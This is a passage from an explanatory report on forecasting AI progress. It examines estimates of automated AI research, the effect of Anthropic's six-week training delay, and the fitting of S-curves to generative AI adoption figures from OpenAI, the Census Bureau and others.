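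After November, many judgement-based forecasts moved closer to the models' forecasts. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and says he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

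These forecasts are no longer independent of the Project's. The forecasters have all read the same METR assessment, and most have read each other's work, so their current agreement around 2027 is weaker evidence than it appears. Combining forecasts worked well for epidemics partly because the teams made different errors.

### Six weeks of delay

Policymakers may care more about what would change the date than about the date itself. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

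The estimate implies that about 95 per cent of the six-week (42-day) delay makes no difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive. That could be right, because smaller-scale research continues during the delay and chips that would have trained the new model can run experiments. If those experiments produce better training methods, the later run will use them and recover most of the lost time.

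The answer depends on how useful those experiments are. If improvements found on small models mostly survive at full scale, delaying one large run does little harm. If researchers can discover the important improvements only by training large models, most of the six weeks could be lost. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers about whether computing power is a bottleneck because of this same unresolved question. Since August the Project's model has explicitly simulated the leading AI model's training run, because software improvements take effect only once a company trains a model with them. This should help, but it doesn't measure how well small experiments replace large ones.

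The effect of Anthropic's delay also depends on what other companies do. If a competitor would reach dangerous capabilities first anyway, the delay doesn't change when they first appear. If other companies delayed as well, the combined effect could be much larger than the sum of the effects of each company delaying alone, because no competitor would still reach those capabilities on the earlier date. The median effect may be close to zero even if the delay matters a lot in a minority of simulations.

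As with the COVID-19 policy comparisons, errors that affect both runs of the model equally may cancel out. But the difference between the runs is sensitive to assumptions about computing power and competitors, which the model's builders had to set by judgment. Anthropic could make part of the estimate testable by publishing how it used the idle chips and whether its software progress slowed during those six weeks.

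## Adoption curves for generative AI

Even if AI speeds up research inside a few companies, the rest of the economy changes only as people and firms adopt what those companies make. Forecasters have tried to predict this adoption with the S-curves they once used for television sets. Companies, statistical agencies and economists all publish adoption figures for generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request), but the figures measure different things, and each has its own curve and ceiling.

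### Different counts, different ceilings

| Measure | Figure | What sets the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| American adults aged 18 to 64 using generative AI | 55%, August 2025 | the number of adults |
| Americans using it for work | 41%, November 2025 | the jobs in which it helps |
| OpenAI's weekly users | 1.2 billion, September 2026 | people online where OpenAI operates |
| American firms using AI | 17 to 20%, December 2025 to May 2026 | the number of firms |
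| Jobs with at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude at some time | 49%, February 2026 | what AI can do |

The first figure comes from a household survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) gives 45 per cent for the same age group two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. By then, 83 per cent of students at the liberal arts college in that study were using generative AI. An adoption curve fitted to students would have started to level off before the general population reached the midpoint of its own curve.

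Some studies count anyone who has ever tried the product as an adopter. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses browsing records and counts a household from its first use of ChatGPT, because people who stop may have switched to a phone app or a competing product. This is sensible for the study's purpose, but it means the count can't fall even if people stop using generative AI.

*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) follows a document-analysis tool that a large company gave to 1,200 staff. Over 18 months, weekly use dipped and then recovered as the company moved the tool from a separate chat window into the software staff normally used. Bass and logistic curves had more than four times the error of a two-part curve built to allow for the dip. The comparison used past data, and the study itself introduced the two-part curve, but the result is unsurprising because a model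 of first purchases can't produce a dip in use.

AI adoption is harder to measure for firms than for individuals. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of firms used AI in the six months to early May. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that 18 per cent of firms, with 32 per cent of all employees, used it around the turn of the year. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) gives a figure of 41 per cent for individuals at about the same time. These figures can all be right, because big firms adopt AI more often and many people use a chatbot at work whether or not their employer counts itself as an AI user.

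The Census series also has a break in November 2025, when the Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in producing goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the reported share of firms using AI rose from about 9 per cent in mid-2025 to 18 per cent by the end of the year. Some of that increase was real, because the rate had grown by 68 per cent in the year before the change, but how much is unknown. An S-curve fitted across the break would show a steep bend, much of it due to the new question.

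The count of different tasks done with Anthropic's model Claude has nearly stopped rising. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that in 49 per cent of jobs, at least a quarter of the tasks had been done with Claude. The share was the same as in its previous report because almost every task in the new sample had appeared before. Yet Claude's user base was growing rapidly. Each task is counted only the first time anybody does it with Claude, so the count can level off while the amount of work done with AI keeps rising.

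None of these figures measures output. Suppose the 41 per cent who use generative AI for work use it for a tenth of their hours, and it saves a quarter of that time. The saving is then 0.41 × 0.1 × 0.25, or about 1 per cent of all working hours. The share of people using it for work can rise at most about two and a half times. The share of hours they use it for and the share of time it saves have far more room to grow, and there is much less data on them. Epoch AI found that ChatGPT messages grew faster than weekly users between June 2024 and June 2025, so user counts probably understate the growth in use.

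### A ceiling from three numbers

OpenAI publishes the best-known adoption series. According to Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman said at the company's developer conference in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million "today". A year later, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users".

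The earlier counts were for ChatGPT, while the 2026 recap names no product. In August, OpenAI (2026) had attributed a count of over a billion to "our products", and another company statement followed the same phrase with a list that included ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work, the coding agent Codex and applications built on OpenAI's models. The difference between the two measures is probably small. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Work and Codex had just over 35 million weekly users between them, about 3 per cent of the total, and some of those people must also use ordinary ChatGPT. By 2 November, according to Sacra, an OpenAI product lead was attributing 1.2 billion users to ChatGPT itself. But the gap could be larger if the September total included people who use other companies' applications built on OpenAI's models.

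Three readings are enough to fix a logistic curve. Take 100 million on 6 November 2023, 800 million on 6 October 2025 and 1,200 million on 29 September 2026. For a logistic curve with ceiling K, the quantity ln(x/(K − x)) rises in a straight line over time. The first two readings are 700 days apart and the last two 358 days apart, so K has to satisfy

[ln(800/(K − 800)) − ln(100/(K − 100))] / 700 = [ln(1200/(K − 1200)) − ln(800/(K − 800))] / 358

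The solution is K ≈ 1,417 million. Initial growth is about 148 per cent a year, continuously compounded, and the inflection point is in early August 2025.

Now raise the last reading by 8 per cent, to 1,296 million, and solve again.

| Last reading | Ceiling | Inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 1,165 million (without the 35 million) | 1.34 billion | – |
| 1,200 million | 1.42 billion | early August 2025 |
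| 1,296 million (8 per cent higher) | 1.64 billion | mid-October 2025 |

An 8 per cent change in one number raises the ceiling by 16 per cent and moves the inflection point by 11 weeks. Rounding could account for part of such a change, since OpenAI usually reports that it has passed a round number, not the exact total.

The choice of dates matters even more than the size of the last reading. OpenAI announced on 31 July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users, CTV News reported. Using that figure instead of the September one gives an estimated ceiling of 1.09 billion, which OpenAI passed within two months. A forecaster in October 2025 who used the 2023 figure, the 500 million of March 2025 and the new 800 million would have estimated a ceiling of 2.1 billion. The estimate went from 2.1 billion to 1.09 billion and back up to 1.42 billion in under a year. The last two estimates are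 pulled towards the latest observation, as are the fits in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*.

The curve was constructed to pass through its three readings, so only the figures between them can test it. OpenAI's other announcements include six such figures. The 2024 figures come from Willison (2024), *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year*, and EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s path to 1 billion users*. The March and August 2025 figures come from Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*, and the February 2026 figure comes directly from OpenAI.

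| Date | Reported (millions) | Three-point curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 200 | 286 | +43% |
| December 2024 | 300 | 385 | +28% |
| March 2025 | 500 | 533 | +7% |
| August 2025 | 700 | 710 | +1% |
| February 2026 | 900 | 991 | +10% |
| July 2026 | 1,000 | 1,152 | +15% |

The curve is too high every time. Actual growth was fast in early 2025 and slower from October 2025 to July 2026, and then the total apparently rose by 200 million users in two months. That last jump may partly reflect the changed wording, or how long OpenAI waited to announce that it had passed a billion. Either way, growth this uneven does not fit a logistic curve with a little noise, and the ceiling of 1.42 billion deserves almost no weight.

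The October 2025 curve predicted 1.45 billion users for late September 2026, which is 21 per cent too high. Continuing the March-to-October rise in a straight line gives a closer forecast of 1.37 billion, which is 14 per cent too high.

Google's figures don't help establish where adoption will level off. Its parent company, Alphabet, said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up 54 per cent from 650 million a year earlier. OpenAI's growth over a similar period was close to that, at 50 per cent. But a monthly count includes people who open the app only once a month, and many people use both products, so the two totals can't be compared or added together.

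### Published forecasts

Few published forecasts of generative AI adoption can be scored. Some give no parameters, many have target dates around 2030, and several don't define "user" clearly enough for anyone to tell whether they came true.

The market-research firm EMARKETER is a partial exception, because it published early and often. In mid-2023, its *The huge surge of new generative AI users will slow* predicted that 34 per cent of Americans would use generative AI by 2025. Bick, Blandin and Deming's figure of 55 per cent covers adults under 65, who make up about 60 per cent of the population. The users in that group alone equal 33 per cent of all Americans, so adding teenagers and pensioners would put the true figure some way above the forecast. EMARKETER's figure in *Generative AI adoption climbed faster than smartphones, tablets* was also too low, at 77.8 million users two years after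 ChatGPT's launch. The survey figure of 45 per cent implies over 90 million in the main working ages.

On EMARKETER's later numbers, though, the 2023 forecast looks almost exactly right. *GenAI platform growth slows as search, shopping, and at-work uses dominate* projects that 45 per cent of Americans will use generative AI monthly in 2026, after growth of 33.4 per cent that year. That implies roughly 34 per cent in 2025, though the estimate is rough because the growth rate is for weekly users and the 45 per cent is for monthly ones. Whether the forecast was right or too low depends on whether someone who used a chatbot once counts as a user.

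EMARKETER's longer forecasts level off, as forecasts for solar power did. *GenAI User Forecast 2025* predicted that about 51 per cent of American internet users would adopt generative AI by 2029. If nine in ten Americans are online, the newer forecast reaches roughly that level in 2026, three years earlier. It then shows growth falling to 8.2 per cent in 2027. That may be right, because the market is much closer to saturation than solar power was, but a year earlier the firm had also expected growth to level off.

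The most explicit S-curve comes from HSBC, which modelled OpenAI's finances in November 2025. The bank projected that users would grow from about 800 million then to 3 billion by 2030, more than twice the ceiling of the three-point fit. Fortune (2025) reports that even the resulting revenue, over $213 billion in 2030, would leave OpenAI $207 billion short of cash. Linear growth between HSBC's two user figures would add about 420 million users a year until the end of 2030, and OpenAI added about 400 million in the first year. Without the bank's yearly path, it is impossible to say whether that growth is ahead of the S-curve or behind it.

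The share of users who pay, one assumption in such models, has risen faster than the user count. HSBC forecast that it would rise from an estimated 5 per cent to 10 per cent by 2030. OpenAI itself projected 8.5 per cent for that year, according to Malik in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI Reportedly Sees 220M Paying ChatGPT Users By 2030*. In December 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had over 100 million paying subscribers, already about 8.3 per cent of weekly users. However, that total includes business plans, while February's total of 50 million did not, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*.

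OpenAI's short-range target for ChatGPT was too optimistic. Hess (2026) reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* that the company aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It got there seven months late, according to The Information. Extending the pace of March to October 2025 would have put the billion in February 2026, which was also too early, though by less. Recent growth was a poor guide to later growth in 2026 too. Altman told staff in February that ChatGPT was again growing by over 10 per cent a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. At 10 per cent a month, ChatGPT would have grown from 900 million users at the end of February to 1.45 billion by the end of July.

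In January 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude use per person would be equal across American states in 2 to 5 years if the current trend continued. By March, the gap between states was closing more slowly, and Anthropic had raised its estimate to 5 to 9 years. The gap between countries had started to widen. The January estimate relied on a trend drawn from a few months of data, so it is not surprising that the trend did not last.

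American firms have the best record of forecasting AI adoption, and they did not use an adoption curve. The Census Bureau asks them whether they expect to use AI within six months. TechInformed reports on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study that compared their answers with what followed. In the third quarter of 2023, the answers implied that the share of firms using AI would grow by over 25 per cent in six months. It grew by 14 per cent, so the firms did about as badly as a forecast of no change. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were. A forecast of no change from 18 per cent would have missed by three percentage points. Managers know what they plan to buy next quarter, which no adoption curve includes, but this probably doesn't help much beyond a year.

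Academic papers have mostly fitted adoption curves after the event or chosen the parameters. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) used S-curves for the spread of AI agents and checked them against several sources. Nine years of a McKinsey survey of companies gave a growth rate of 0.25. Another source implied an eightfold rise in one year, or a rate of about 2.1. The share of American job advertisements mentioning AI gave a rate of 0.13 and an inflection point in 2030, whereas the paper's own curves have inflection points in 2024 to 2025. The paper reasonably objects that job advertisements measure the demand for AI specialists, not the use of agents. But a forecaster who can choose among series with inflection points five or six years apart can support very different forecasts.

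*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that a single logistic curve is biased low for AI because each wave of new capabilities raises the ceiling, as happened with electricity and computing. It therefore adds up three curves, for older machine learning, generative and agentic AI, and autonomous AI. The objection seems right, and it is a serious problem for any forecast that infers a ceiling from 2026 user counts. The three-curve model is less convincing, because it changes the timing but still requires someone to choose the final level in advance. On the paper's ten-point scale, the three ceilings are 4.0, 3.5 and 2.5, which add up to the same 10 as the single curve they replace.

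### Does use turn quickly into economic change?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between the invention of a method, its development into products and its diffusion through the economy. They expect diffusion to stay slow because organisations have to change how they work before they gain much. On this view, a chatbot could have a billion users while the economy changes gradually over decades.

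People who expect faster change reply that earlier technologies needed new wiring, machines or factories, whereas an AI agent can work with the software and written instructions an office already has. An agent could also do some of the reorganising, for instance by connecting a firm's old databases or rewriting its procedures. If so, better AI would shorten the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on.

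The Census Bureau's data are the best evidence for slow diffusion. More than three years after ChatGPT's launch, about four in five American firms reported no use of AI in any part of their business. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37 per cent used it, while use among firms with fewer than 20 barely changed between December and May. A firm can answer yes even if its only use is one person drafting advertisements with a chatbot. The Bureau of Economic Analysis found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

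Anthropic's data on user experience support the same conclusion, though less firmly. People who had used Claude for at least six months had about a 10 per cent higher success rate in their conversations, and a gap of around 4 percentage points remained after adjusting for the task, the model and the country. If practice explains the gap, firms will need time to get good results even from an excellent model. But people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, and Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded.

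Evidence for fast diffusion comes mostly from AI companies and from software work. Fortune (2026) put Codex at 1.6 million weekly users in early March, with firms such as Cisco and Nvidia giving it to whole teams of developers. By June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) claimed over 5 million. About a fifth of them were knowledge workers outside software development, and that group was growing more than three times as fast as the developers. The September figure of 35 million includes ChatGPT Work, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but the rise is steep with or without it. Even 35 million is only about 3 per cent of OpenAI's weekly users.

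ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. Fast uptake by consumers doesn't show fast change inside firms, but OpenAI argues that it helps, because businesses run shorter pilots when their staff already know ChatGPT from home. That is plausible, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying so. Anthropic's *Economic Index* found that AI use was concentrated in a few places and tasks, as with earlier technologies, but judged that the pattern was unfolding faster.

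The two sides are partly describing different kinds of use, which the first table lists in separate rows. Personal use has spread very fast, while use by firms has spread at a more ordinary pace. The two sides do disagree about whether agents will speed up use by firms, and small firms offer a good test. Small firms have few technical staff and little money for consultants, so if agents can deploy themselves, these firms should gain the most and start to catch up with large ones. They had not started to catch up by May 2026, but most of the growth in agents came after that, so the Census figures for late 2026 and 2027 will be much better evidence than anything available so far.

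A finding of slow adoption would not be evidence against a fast takeoff in AI research, because the companies that build AI agents are best placed to reorganise around them. Anthropic could hand a quarter of its research work to AI in a year when most small firms had not used AI.
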